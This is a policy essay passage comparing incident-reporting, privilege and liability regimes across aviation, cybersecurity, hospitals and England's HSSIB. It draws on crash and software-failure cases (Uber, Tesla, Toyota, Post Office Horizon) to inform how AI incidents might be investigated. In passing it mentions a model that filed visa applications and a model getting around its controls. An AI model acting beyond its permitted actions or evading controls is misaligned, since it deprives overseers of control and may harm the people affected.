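The American system began after a crash that a shared report might have prevented. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach in the same way and narrowly avoided crashing. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

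The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports in 1976. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System removes names and other identifying details before adding a report to a public database.

If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, a pilot who reported it to NASA within ten days can still avoid a fine or suspension, though the FAA may record the violation. This protection doesn't cover deliberate acts, crimes, accidents or lack of competence, or pilots the FAA has found in violation within the previous five years. NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the names attached.

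The scheme gives no immunity from civil suits, and an airline can still discipline a pilot for something it discovers independently. Pilots, controllers and others still file roughly 100,000 reports a year, so they evidently don't need protection from every consequence, although pilots rarely pay damages personally and so may not think much about them. The immunity the scheme does offer has been in place from the start, so there is no earlier period without it to compare.

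### Lawyers and the missing cyber report

Computer security offers better evidence on civil liability. A company that loses customers' data can expect lawsuits, and its lawyers often take charge of the response. They may hire the forensic investigators themselves, because a court is then more likely to treat the findings as privileged.

In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) examined how this affects investigations. Baker (2022) says in *The Cyberlaw Podcast* that they interviewed corporate security teams, breach lawyers, forensic investigators and insurers. A companion paper, *Lessons Lost*, drew on 69 expert interviews, according to the abstract Schneier reproduces in *How Attorneys Are Harming Cybersecurity Incident Response*.

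The interviews suggest that some of the most useful findings never get written down. Lawyers often discourage a written report or limit who can read it. According to the study's text as quoted by The Stack, if investigators write one, lawyers tell them to avoid "gratuitous language", such as a statement that some measure is best practice. Such a statement could help an engineer decide what to fix, but a plaintiff could cite it to argue that the company had fallen short. Even before any breach, lawyers shape risk assessments to avoid leaving a paper trail, according to the FAIR Institute's *Academic Study Uncovers How Legal Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*.

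Court decisions have given lawyers good reason for caution. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to give plaintiffs a security firm's report on its 2019 data breach. The bank would probably have commissioned a similar report without any lawsuit, and it had shared this one with about 50 employees and four regulators. According to legal advice published by JD Supra, wide circulation weakens privilege, and reports full of technical findings and recommended repairs are harder to protect because they look like business documents. Plaintiffs are therefore most likely to obtain the kind of report that would help engineers prevent another breach.

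The research cannot show how many attacks better reports would have prevented, and the companies also feared regulators. But it identifies one way the prospect of a lawsuit changes what a software company records about its own failure. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* proposes protecting the response to an attack while requiring companies to disclose specific forensic evidence and analysis. Under such a rule, the triage vendor's staff could discuss the update candidly, but the vendor would have to disclose its test results.

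### Hospitals that admit mistakes

American hospitals used to tell doctors to say as little as possible after an error. In 2001 the University of Michigan's health system began investigating injuries promptly, explaining them to patients, and offering an apology and compensation if its care had been substandard. It still defended care it considered reasonable.

Allen Kachalia and colleagues compared the hospital's claims before and after the change, using records from 1995 to 2007. New claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 per 100,000 patient visits and admissions, and lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75. Average monthly liability costs fell by more than half. Malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan towards the end of the period, so the programme may not have caused all of the decline.

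Later results were more modest. A 2018 study compared four Massachusetts hospitals that had introduced similar programmes with hospitals that had not. Some of the four did better on new claims and legal costs, and none did worse on liability. Disclosure seems less dangerous to a hospital than its lawyers feared. But a hospital can choose which payments to offer, and an AI developer facing thousands of similar injuries might find the same policy far more expensive.

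These studies mostly counted claims, which are a poor measure of candour. In an evaluation of a programme at the University of Illinois hospital in Chicago, Bruce Lambert and colleagues reported in 2016 that staff incident reports nearly doubled while claims fell by half. The programme changed how managers responded to errors but did not give staff new immunity from lawsuits.

Most American states have also passed laws that stop plaintiffs from using a doctor's apology as evidence. Many of these laws cover only expressions of sympathy, so a plaintiff cannot use "I'm sorry this happened" but can still use "I gave you the wrong dose." In a 2019 study, Benjamin McMichael, Larry Van Horn and Kip Viscusi examined claims against doctors in one specialty across the country. After the laws passed, doctors who did not regularly perform surgery faced more lawsuits and larger payments, but there was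 no clear effect on surgeons. An apology may alert a patient to an error they would have missed, and the patient may be more likely to sue if no compensation comes with it.

An earlier study by Benjamin Ho and Elaine Liu was more favourable, finding faster settlements and smaller payments in severe cases. But neither study counted how often doctors apologised, so they don't show whether the laws made doctors more open.

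### The American privilege for safety reports

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects information about errors that American hospitals prepare for approved patient safety organisations, which collect and analyse reports from many hospitals. Plaintiffs generally cannot obtain this information through discovery or use it in court. They can still obtain the patient's medical record and other documents the hospital keeps for other purposes.

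By 2019, 59% of general acute-care hospitals worked with one of these organisations, according to the health department's inspector general. Of those, 80% said the feedback had helped prevent further harm. That is encouraging, but it is the hospitals' own opinion, and after 14 years about two in five had not joined.

Courts have also disagreed about what the privilege covers. In 2017 Florida's Supreme Court ruled that it did not protect incident reports that state law already required hospitals to produce. If Congress copied the Act for AI, developers could face the same difficulty, because states already require some incident reports. A developer would probably have to keep its compulsory report separate from its protected analysis, and its lawyers would have an incentive to put as much as possible in the protected analysis.

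### England's protected investigations

England gives investigators stronger powers. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which began work in October 2023, is modelled on transport accident boards. It can require people to answer questions and hand over documents, though they may refuse to incriminate themselves or reveal legally privileged material. Anyone who refuses without a reasonable excuse can be fined.

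The *Health and Care Act 2022* prohibits England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) from disclosing almost anything it holds for an investigation, unless the material is already lawfully public. An investigator who knowingly breaks this rule commits an offence. HSSIB's reports are normally inadmissible in civil and criminal cases, employment tribunals and proceedings before professional regulators. These rules protect a nurse who speaks to investigators much better than the American rule for the National Transportation Safety Board would. The American rule bars the use of the board's reports in damages suits but leaves witness interviews open to the public.

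Schedule 14 to the *Health and Care Act 2022* allows some exceptions. HSSIB may pass material to someone who can deal with a serious and continuing safety risk, or disclose it to help investigate offences such as lying to its investigators. Anyone else must apply to the High Court. The judge may order disclosure only if the interests of justice outweigh both the risk of deterring future witnesses and any harm to efforts to improve patient safety. The court applies the same test when deciding whether to admit a report as evidence.

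A case under a similar aviation rule suggests applicants will often lose. The coroner investigating the 2015 Shoreham air show crash, which killed 11 people, wanted protected material from the official investigation. A doctor, a friend of the pilot, had suggested investigators had overlooked a form of mental impairment caused by lack of oxygen. The High Court refused the request, citing the substantial harm that routine disclosure would cause, according to 2 Hare Court (2022).

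The law protects what people tell HSSIB, but it doesn't make the underlying facts secret. HSSIB's *Sharing information* explains that other investigators can interview the same staff and obtain the same patient notes. If HSSIB investigated the triage case, a nurse could tell it that managers had ignored warnings about removing the second check. The patient's lawyers could not normally obtain that statement, but they could still question the nurse and demand the hospital's emails.

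Compared by the fears they address, the four schemes differ considerably:

| Scheme | Punishment of the person who speaks | Civil damages | Publicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish aviation law | No prosecution or discipline, with exceptions | Authorities may not release the report | Only anonymised summaries |
| US aviation reporting | FAA may waive its penalty; employer can still act on other evidence | No immunity | NASA removes names |
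| US Patient Safety Act | Employer may not retaliate for a good-faith report | Report privileged; medical records available | Report confidential |
| HSSIB | Statement normally secret; employer can investigate separately | Statement and report normally unusable; original records available | No names of people or organisations |

### What patients' families object to

HSSIB also keeps its evidence secret from the patient. Before the law passed, the charity Action against Medical Accidents (AvMA) argued that families need to see the evidence to correct mistakes in it. AvMA's *The draft Health Service Safety Investigations Bill and “Safe Space”* (2017) points out that an expert group advising on HSSIB's predecessor had recommended giving families all relevant information about the patient's treatment.

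HJA's *The Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch (HSIB)*, written by a claimants' solicitor, describes a mother who asked the predecessor body for the staff statements and expert reports behind its findings on her son's birth. The body refused, and the data protection regulator upheld the refusal even before the new Act took effect. Although she could read the conclusions, she had no way to check whether the experts had the facts right.

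AvMA also argued that the government had misunderstood what staff feared. AvMA's *Briefing on Department of Health proposal to extend “safe space” arrangements* (2016) reports that health workers mostly feared unfair treatment by their employers or regulators. The National Health Service (NHS), rather than the individual doctor or nurse, normally pays damages for negligence in its hospitals. The charity knew of no evidence that legal privilege had improved investigations in the United States, Australia or Canada, and pointed out that Sweden gives patients and families everything its investigators obtain.

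Supporters replied in HSJ, a health-service trade journal, that secrecy during an investigation makes the published report more detailed and gives no immunity for gross negligence. HSSIB says staff have told it things they might not tell an employer, including about poor relationships with colleagues and warnings that were ignored. That supports confidentiality, but it doesn't show that the investigators needed to keep a patient's own evidence from her. According to AvMA, HSSIB's predecessor had reported no trouble getting staff to cooperate under weaker rules.

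In May 2026 the government proposed abolishing HSSIB and transferring its work to the Care Quality Commission, which regulates hospitals. In its *Health Bill* (2026), the Department of Health and Social Care promised to keep protected material from the commission's other staff. But according to Patient Safety Learning, the commission warned of a conflict of interest, because its regulators might ask a court for reports that its investigators were trying to keep secret.

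Patient Safety Learning's *Proposals to transfer the Health Services Safety Investigations Body functions* (2026) reports that the government dropped the plan in October. The Department of Health and Social Care now says the bill will preserve HSSIB's current legal status. A promise of confidentiality is harder to believe when it comes from someone who works for the regulator, and American pilots had raised much the same concern about the FAA fifty years earlier.

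### Silence where lawsuits are rare

Nearly two-fifths of NHS staff say they do not feel safe raising concerns, according to Patient Safety Learning (2026), even though they have little reason to fear damages. The survey question covers more than accidents, but the result suggests that fear of damages is not the main obstacle to candour, and that many people protected from lawsuits would still feel unsafe speaking up at work.

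Doctors' attitudes also suggest that fear of lawsuits does not dominate their thinking about disclosing errors. Thomas Gallagher and colleagues surveyed 2,637 American and Canadian doctors for a 2006 study. The two groups had similar views and experiences of telling patients about errors, although Canadian doctors face fewer malpractice suits. If fear of lawsuits dominated, the groups should have differed somewhat. Doctors may, however, behave less honourably than they say they would in a survey.

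Some errors go unreported because nobody recognises them as errors. In 2012 the US health department's inspector general found that hospital reporting systems had captured only about 14% of the harm that Medicare patients suffered. Staff did not think they had to report most of the missing events, so immunity would have done little to get them reported. The triage nurse might also have moved the woman up the queue without realising that she had corrected a software fault.

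Companies sometimes disclose damaging facts without immunity. Anthropic told the government about the visa applications its model had filed, although it knew the disclosure would be embarrassing. A developer may judge that the facts will come out anyway, or that customers and officials will trust it more if it speaks first. These motives are strongest when an outsider could discover the incident, and may be weak when the failure appears only in the company's own logs.

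### Cruise's incomplete account

The robotaxi company Cruise gave regulators an incomplete account of a crash, even though it had a licence and a reputation to protect. On 2 October 2023, a driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise staff met officials the next day and tried to play a video showing the whole sequence. Internet problems interrupted the video in several meetings, and the staff did not mention the dragging aloud. Cruise's initial written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, also left out the dragging. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before those meetings, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise later hired to investigate.

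The law firm Cruise hired blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It found that executives had been preoccupied with correcting news coverage that wrongly suggested their car had caused the initial collision, but it did not find that they had set out to deceive officials. On this account, commercial embarrassment mattered more to the executives than damages, so a rule keeping Cruise's statements out of civil court might have changed very little. But the firm had less reason than an independent board to reach the harshest conclusion, because Cruise was paying it.

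California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The later penalties were small by comparison:

- $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission, in 2024;
- $1.5 million to NHTSA, in September 2024;
- $500,000 in a criminal case, in November 2024, when Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation.

General Motors, which owned most of Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxi business the following month. The crash was not the only reason, but losing the permits had hurt Cruise far more than the fines. It had also given the company a reason to be more open. In January 2024, while trying to regain regulators' trust, Cruise published Quinn Emanuel's critical report on its conduct. A regulator that can stop a company from operating may get a fuller account than one that can only fine it, although Cruise did not give a full account on the first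 day, when it would have been most useful, despite the risk of losing its permits.

### What AI companies have to fear

AI engineers seldom need a licence and would rarely have to pay damages themselves, so their situation is more like that of NHS staff than of Danish controllers. Their main risk is losing a well-paid job and perhaps valuable shares. California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain safety staff who report catastrophic risks, but it would not cover the engineer who knew about the skipped triage test. To hear from that engineer, a board would need a rule against retaliation as well as protection for the statement.

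Their employers are in much the same position as companies after a data breach. A candid report on an AI incident may set out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time. Hoefer points out that these details would help prevent another incident but be just as useful to a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor. An AI developer that expects to be in court will probably ask the same kind of lawyer to manage its review, with the same effect on what its engineers write down.

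AI developers have another reason to stay silent that hospitals mostly lack. Explaining how a model got around its controls could reveal training methods or unreleased abilities to a competitor, and could show attackers a weakness the developer has not yet fixed. Keeping the explanation out of court would solve neither problem. The developer would need to trust the investigators to keep some technical details secret, even from other companies with an interest in the findings.

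Removing names from reports works well in aviation because thousands of pilots fly the same types of aircraft. Only a few companies build frontier models, and their engineers could often guess which company a report described. Investigators could leave out more detail, or let the developer redact it, but another developer might need that detail to check whether its own model had the same fault.

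## What boards and lawsuits each found in the same cases

Independent investigators and injured people's lawyers have seldom examined the same software failure in depth. The closest examples are a fatal crash involving an Uber test car, two fatal crashes of Teslas on Autopilot, sudden acceleration in Toyota cars, and the British Post Office's faulty accounting system. The NTSB investigated the Uber crash and one of the Tesla crashes. NASA studied Toyota's software for the road safety regulator, and a public inquiry examined the Post Office scandal. Those two investigations did not have to decide who was liable, although accident boards did not conduct them. The Toyota and Post Office systems were also conventional software, which experts can read line by line.

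### Uber in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted to drive itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary, was in the driver's seat.

Uber, Volvo and Arizona's transport department all took part in the investigation as parties. Uber gave investigators the recordings from the car's sensors and cameras, and replayed the minutes before the crash for them. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) sets out what the software did, counting back from the impact:

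- 5.6 seconds: radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle;
- 5.2 to 2.7 seconds: the classification switched repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other";
- 2.6 seconds: the software decided she was a bicycle, and then predicted that she would travel along the next lane;
- 1.5 seconds: she became "other" again, now partly in the car's lane, and the software planned to steer around her;
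- 1.2 seconds: the software recognised a bicycle directly in its path, too late to steer around it, and began a one-second pause during which it would not brake;
- 0.2 seconds: the pause ended, and the car sounded an alert and began to slow gently.

Vasquez took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The software never identified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was walking steadily across the road.

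Uber's engineers had added the pause because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision. Otherwise, the car slowed gradually and relied on the operator to intervene. Volvo's emergency braking was off whenever Uber's software was driving, because both companies thought the two systems would interfere. When Volvo simulated the crash with its system on, the car missed Herzberg in 17 of 20 versions and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

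The board then asked why Uber had relied so heavily on one person. The company's self-driving division had no safety department, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. In autumn 2017 it had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, which let it put more cars on the road. A camera recorded the operator, but managers seldom checked the recordings, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had ever reviewed Vasquez's. She had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. The board's vice chairman said in a statement that she glanced at her phone 23 times in the three minutes before the crash.

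The board named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, Uber's weak supervision of its operators, Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's lax oversight of testing.

There was hardly any damages suit to compare this with, because Uber had settled with Herzberg's family by 29 March, 11 days after the crash, and their lawyer would not reveal the terms, according to *Uber Settles With Family of Victim Killed in Self-Driving Car Accident* (Vanian, 2018). The settlement spared the family years of litigation but gave other developers no information about the software, which they learned a great deal about from the board's report, published 20 months later.

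### The prosecution of the safety driver

Prosecutors cleared Uber of criminal liability in March 2019 (Meyer, *Uber Cleared Over Arizona Pedestrian's Self-Driving Car Death*, 2019). They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, 2023). The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer argued that Uber shared the blame because it had taken the second person out of the car, but no jury had to weigh that argument because she pleaded guilty.

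The case also shows the limits of promising not to assign blame. The board could not punish Vasquez, but the police could, so she had good reason to be careful about what she told either. She told the board's investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet. The tablet's data showed she had not touched it around that time, and streaming records the police obtained showed a television programme playing on her account throughout the trip. Her lawyers later said the programme was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a work messaging app on another phone.

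Uber stopped road testing the day after the crash, and a week later Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test. The company resumed testing in Pittsburgh that December at no more than 25 mph, with two people in each car and real-time monitoring of the driver's attention. It kept Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the one-second pause and changed the software to remember an object's earlier positions. It had also set up a safety department. Uber simulated the Tempe crash with software from September 2018 and found that the car would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact, in time to prevent it.

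The board deserves only part of the credit for these changes. Uber made them under heavy public pressure, after an internal assessment and an outside review. But the board's investigators told Uber about safety problems as they found them, so the company did not have to wait for the final report.

### Tesla in Mountain View

Five days after the Tempe crash, Walter Huang, an Apple engineer, died on a highway in Mountain View, California. Tesla's Autopilot was controlling the speed and steering of his Model X, a task that still requires the driver to stay attentive and ready to take over. The car left its lane where an exit ramp splits from the highway and hit a concrete barrier at about 71 mph.

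Tesla joined the NTSB's investigation as a party but kept making public statements about the crash. After the board judged one statement incomplete and speculative, its chairman wrote to Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, confirming that the company was no longer a party (NTSB, 2018). Tesla said it had withdrawn, which left it free to release information (Korosec, 2018, *Tesla Withdraws From NTSB Fatal Model X Crash Investigation*). It also accused the board of caring more about headlines than safety (Fortune, 2018).

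The quarrel does not seem to have stopped the investigation. The board obtained performance data from the car and released about 500 pages of factual material on the crash, according to ISHN. In February 2020 it concluded that Autopilot had steered the car out of its lane because of the system's limitations, and that Huang had not reacted, probably because he was playing a game on his phone and trusted Autopilot too much. Tesla's weak monitoring of drivers had made that inattention easier.

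NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* also explains why the impact was so severe. An earlier crash had wrecked the cushion in front of the barrier. The highway patrol had not reported the damage, and the state's transport department was slow to repair such equipment. The damaged cushion could also have led to the death of someone driving an ordinary car.

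The board made nine recommendations to regulators, a standards body and phone makers, including Apple, but none to Tesla. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said Tesla, unlike five other carmakers, had ignored the recommendations it received in 2017, according to Insurance Journal's *Safety Board Hits Tesla Autopilot Design, Regulator’s ‘Misguided’ Approach* (2020). The board also criticised the regulator, NHTSA, which had sent teams to 14 Tesla crashes but taken no action against the company.

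Huang's family sued Tesla in 2019, and their lawyers used depositions to ask what the company had known about inattentive drivers. Carrier Management (2024) carried a Reuters report on the transcripts. The employee Tesla had chosen as best qualified to testify about Autopilot knew of no research done before Huang's death into how well drivers could take over when the system failed. Before the crash, Tesla had considered using a camera to monitor drivers, but it did not introduce camera monitoring until May 2021. The lawyers also had a March 2016 email in which Tesla's then president said he had become so comfortable with Autopilot that he missed exits while absorbed in emails and calls.

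In another deposition, Ashok Elluswamy, the director of Autopilot software, testified about a 2016 promotional video in which a Tesla appeared to drive itself across town. He said the video did not show what customers could buy at the time. Reuters' *Tesla video promoting self-driving was staged, engineer testifies* reports that the car followed a route mapped in advance, that drivers intervened during test runs, and that one test car hit a fence while trying to park.

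The board and the lawyers found the same weakness in the design. The board found it about four years sooner and also identified causes outside Tesla. The depositions added evidence about the company's decisions, which an engineer at another carmaker could also learn from. Associated Press' *Tesla settles wrongful death lawsuit brought by family of Apple engineer* (2024) reports that Tesla then settled for an undisclosed amount the day before the trial was due to begin in April 2024. The public knows about the testimony mainly because journalists had obtained it before the settlement.

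In December 2023 Tesla recalled more than two million cars to add driver alerts. The recall followed a long investigation by NHTSA, which can order recalls, so it isn't clear that either the board or the lawsuit caused it. Consumer Reports tested two cars after the update and still found problems.

### Tesla in Key Largo

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed Benavides Leon and severely injured Angulo.

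The Florida Highway Patrol, rather than the NTSB, investigated the crash. But after an earlier Autopilot death, the NTSB had already recommended in 2017 that carmakers restrict systems like Autopilot to the conditions they were designed for, which in Autopilot's case were mainly highways.

Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame* (2025) uses trial transcripts to trace what happened to the crash data. The trade site is openly hostile to Tesla here, but its account is detailed. Within about three minutes of the crash, the car sent video and other data to Tesla's servers and deleted its own copy. A police investigator asked one of Tesla's lawyers whether he needed a subpoena. The lawyer said a letter would do and told him what to put in it. Tesla then sent him call logs and an owner's manual, but no Autopilot data. When the investigator took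 the car's computers to a Tesla service centre that June, a technician said their data was corrupted.

The victims' lawyers also asked for the file, and Tesla told them it did not exist. In late 2024 the court let the lawyers' experts copy the memory chip in the Autopilot computer. The copy contained detailed crash data, the missing file's name and its location on Tesla's servers. The lawyers used the name and location to subpoena the server logs. In May 2025, with a hearing on penalties approaching, Tesla produced the file.

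Thadani and Siddiqui reported in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that a self-described hacker working for the plaintiffs had decoded the chip. Tesla's lawyer admitted that the company had been "clumsy" but denied that it had hidden anything. "We thought we didn't have them, and then it turned out we did," he said, according to ITC.ua.

The data showed that Autopilot was on and that the car's map marked the area as restricted for automatic steering. The car had neither switched Autopilot off nor alerted the driver, McGee, to take over immediately. Tesla blamed McGee and said he had overridden Autopilot's speed control by keeping his foot on the accelerator. McGee admitted that he had been distracted.

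In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Tesla's share of the compensatory damages was $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla had earlier turned down a $60 million settlement, according to Electrek (2026). McGee had settled with the plaintiffs separately.

The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, lists the appeal as pending in *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) and argues that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to throw out the judgment or else cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's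 *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The victims could still receive much less than the jury awarded, or nothing from Tesla.

An accident board might have obtained the file sooner, since it could have subpoenaed Tesla in the first week. But the board would have needed to know what to ask for, and might have accepted an assurance that no such data existed. The plaintiffs' lawyers kept looking for six years because their case depended on the file.

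### Toyota's throttle software

In August 2009 a floor mat trapped the accelerator pedal of a Lexus near San Diego, and the car sped out of control and crashed, killing four people. Toyota, which makes Lexus cars, recalled millions of vehicles because floor mats could trap the pedal or the pedal itself could stick. Many drivers with similar stories suspected the electronics, and Congress wanted an independent answer. NHTSA asked NASA to find out whether the electronic throttle could open without the driver pressing the pedal.

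NASA's engineers spent about ten months on the study. They examined more than 280,000 lines of Toyota's code, tested the hardware and exposed cars to electromagnetic interference. Toyota supplied the code and explained how the system worked. The engineers were answering a technical question from the regulator and did not have an accident board's broad mandate to investigate the causes of particular crashes.

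Their report, published in February 2011 with Toyota's confidential details blacked out, found no electronic fault that could produce the large throttle openings drivers had described. It cautioned that this did not rule one out. When Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood announced the result, he said "The verdict is in" and left out that caution.

By then Jean Bookout and the family of Barbara Schwarz were suing over a September 2007 crash in Oklahoma. Bookout was driving a 2005 Toyota Camry that would not slow down as she left a highway. She was badly injured, and Schwarz, her passenger, died.

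The plaintiffs' software expert, Michael Barr, and his colleagues had more than a year to read Toyota's code, far longer than NASA, in a guarded room with no internet access. At the trial in October 2013, Barr testified that a single corrupted bit of memory could stop a task on the throttle computer. The throttle could then stay open, and several safeguards meant to catch such a failure would stop working too. The experts had produced this effect in test cars by deliberately introducing the fault.

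NASA believed that the computer's main memory could detect and correct corrupted bits, because Toyota had told it so. Barr also told the jury that the memory in the 2005 Camry had no such protection. If he was right, NASA had ruled out one kind of failure based on incorrect information from Toyota.

The jury awarded $1.5 million each to Bookout and Schwarz's family, and found that Toyota had acted with reckless disregard. The two sides reached a confidential settlement before the jury could set punitive damages. Toyota soon began negotiating settlements in several hundred similar cases.

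Engineers still disagree about what the evidence proves. Barr showed that the software could fail in this way, but such a failure would leave no trace in the car, so nobody could show directly that it had happened to Bookout. Toyota denied that its software was to blame. NHTSA had inspected dozens of other crashed Toyotas, and most of their data recorders showed little or no braking, which suggested that drivers had pressed the wrong pedal. Pedal error could explain most of the crashes without explaining Bookout's.

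Outsiders cannot settle the argument, because the code and most of Barr's written report remain confidential. They can read Barr's testimony and NASA's redacted report, but they cannot check either against the code. Toyota made the most useful safety change before either came out, when it began in 2010 to fit new models with a system that cuts engine power if the driver presses the brake and accelerator together.

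In March 2014 Toyota agreed to pay $1.2 billion to end a criminal investigation and admitted misleading customers about the floor mats and sticking pedals. The admission did not cover the throttle software.

### The Post Office and Horizon

Britain's Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches in 1999. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run most branches, had to cover any shortfall the system reported. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases based on Horizon data. The Post Office brought most of the prosecutions itself and insisted that the system was reliable. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence otherwise, and the subpostmasters had no access to that evidence.

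In 2012, under pressure from members of Parliament, the Post Office hired a firm of forensic accountants, Second Sight, to carry out an independent investigation. Its interim report a year later described faults in Horizon and poor support for branches. Second Sight had no legal powers and depended on the Post Office's cooperation. When it asked for the prosecution files, the Post Office restricted its access, and in 2015 it ended the firm's contract.

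A group of 555 claimants led by Alan Bates, a former subpostmaster, then sued in the High Court. The Post Office resisted giving them Fujitsu's log of known errors, but the court process eventually brought out thousands of entries, which experts for both sides examined along with other technical records. In December 2019 the judge, Peter Fraser, ruled that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls and that the early version was "not remotely robust". He also found that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office had denied for years.

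That ruling almost went unpublished. The two sides had settled five days earlier for £57.75 million, but the trial on Horizon was over and the judge published his decision anyway. After lawyers and the investors who had funded the case took their share, about £12 million was left, or roughly £20,000 for each claimant, many of whom had lost their homes and businesses.

The ruling gave convicted subpostmasters the evidence they needed to appeal. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021. Parliament overturned hundreds more in 2024, after a television drama drew wide public attention to the scandal.

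The government set up an inquiry in September 2020 and, the following June, gave it legal powers to require people to produce documents and testify under oath. The Inquiries Act 2005 prevents such an inquiry from ruling on anyone's civil or criminal liability, though it can criticise people by name. Witnesses could refuse to answer questions that might incriminate them, but they had no general promise that their evidence would not be used in a prosecution, and the police were following the hearings.

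Nearly 300 people gave evidence in public. Besides the software, the hearings covered how Fujitsu had prepared evidence for trials, how the Post Office's investigators treated suspects, and how its lawyers and executives responded to warnings. The Post Office had waived legal privilege over much of its material, so the inquiry could read legal advice that the claimants in the group suit had not been able to see.

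The first volume of the inquiry's final report, published in July 2025, found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the early system could produce errors. It also found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal, and it criticised the government's compensation schemes as slow and unfair. By then the schemes had paid out more than £1 billion, far more than the claimants had won through the lawsuit.

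A comparable inquiry would have been unlikely without the lawsuit. Ministers had accepted the Post Office's assurances for two decades before a High Court judge found that those assurances were wrong.

### Wider causes and harder evidence

| Case | Official investigation | Legal case | Still secret or disputed | What victims received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe, 2018 | NTSB, 2019: faulty classification, delayed braking, inattentive operator, weak safety culture | Settled in 11 days; safety driver pleaded guilty in 2023 | Settlement terms; which phone the driver was watching | Undisclosed sum |
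| Tesla, Mountain View, 2018 | NTSB, 2020: Autopilot's limits, distracted driver, weak monitoring, broken crash cushion | Depositions on what Tesla knew and had not studied; settled in 2024 | Settlement terms; whether Tesla quit the investigation or was removed | Undisclosed sum |
| Tesla, Key Largo, 2019 | Police inquiry that did not obtain the Autopilot data | Experts recovered the data; jury found Tesla 33% responsible in 2025 | Whether Tesla hid the file; appeal pending | $243 million awarded against Tesla, under appeal |
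| Toyota, crash in 2007 | NASA, 2011: no electronic cause found, but not ruled out | Experts showed in 2013 how the software could fail | Source code; whether the fault occurred in this crash | $3 million verdict, then an undisclosed settlement |
| Post Office Horizon, from 1999 | Public inquiry, first report 2025: staff knew or should have known of errors | High Court found bugs and remote access in 2019 | Individual criminal liability | About £12 million after costs; later more than £1 billion from public schemes |

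The NTSB and the Horizon inquiry found more of the organisational causes than the lawsuits did. Their task was to explain the whole failure, so they also looked at regulators, a highway department and the handling of prosecutions. The Huang depositions show that lawyers can also uncover a company's internal decisions, but only at the company they are suing. NASA had excellent engineers but a narrower question, and it learned little about how Toyota developed its software.

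The lawsuits did better when an organisation denied that evidence existed or that its system was at fault. In Key Largo and in the Horizon case, people with a great deal at stake refused to accept the first answer and had a court's support in challenging it. They also needed some initial evidence, such as a memory chip that had survived the crash. Uber gave the NTSB its data, so the Tempe investigation is a poor guide to how a board would handle a developer that withheld its logs.

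### Why these cases are a poor sample

All of these cases became famous, usually because somebody had died and a report or trial had uncovered something damaging. A lawsuit that fails because the company hid its data looks to outsiders like a lawsuit with no merit. Weak investigations also go unnoticed, since few people remember a report that missed the cause.

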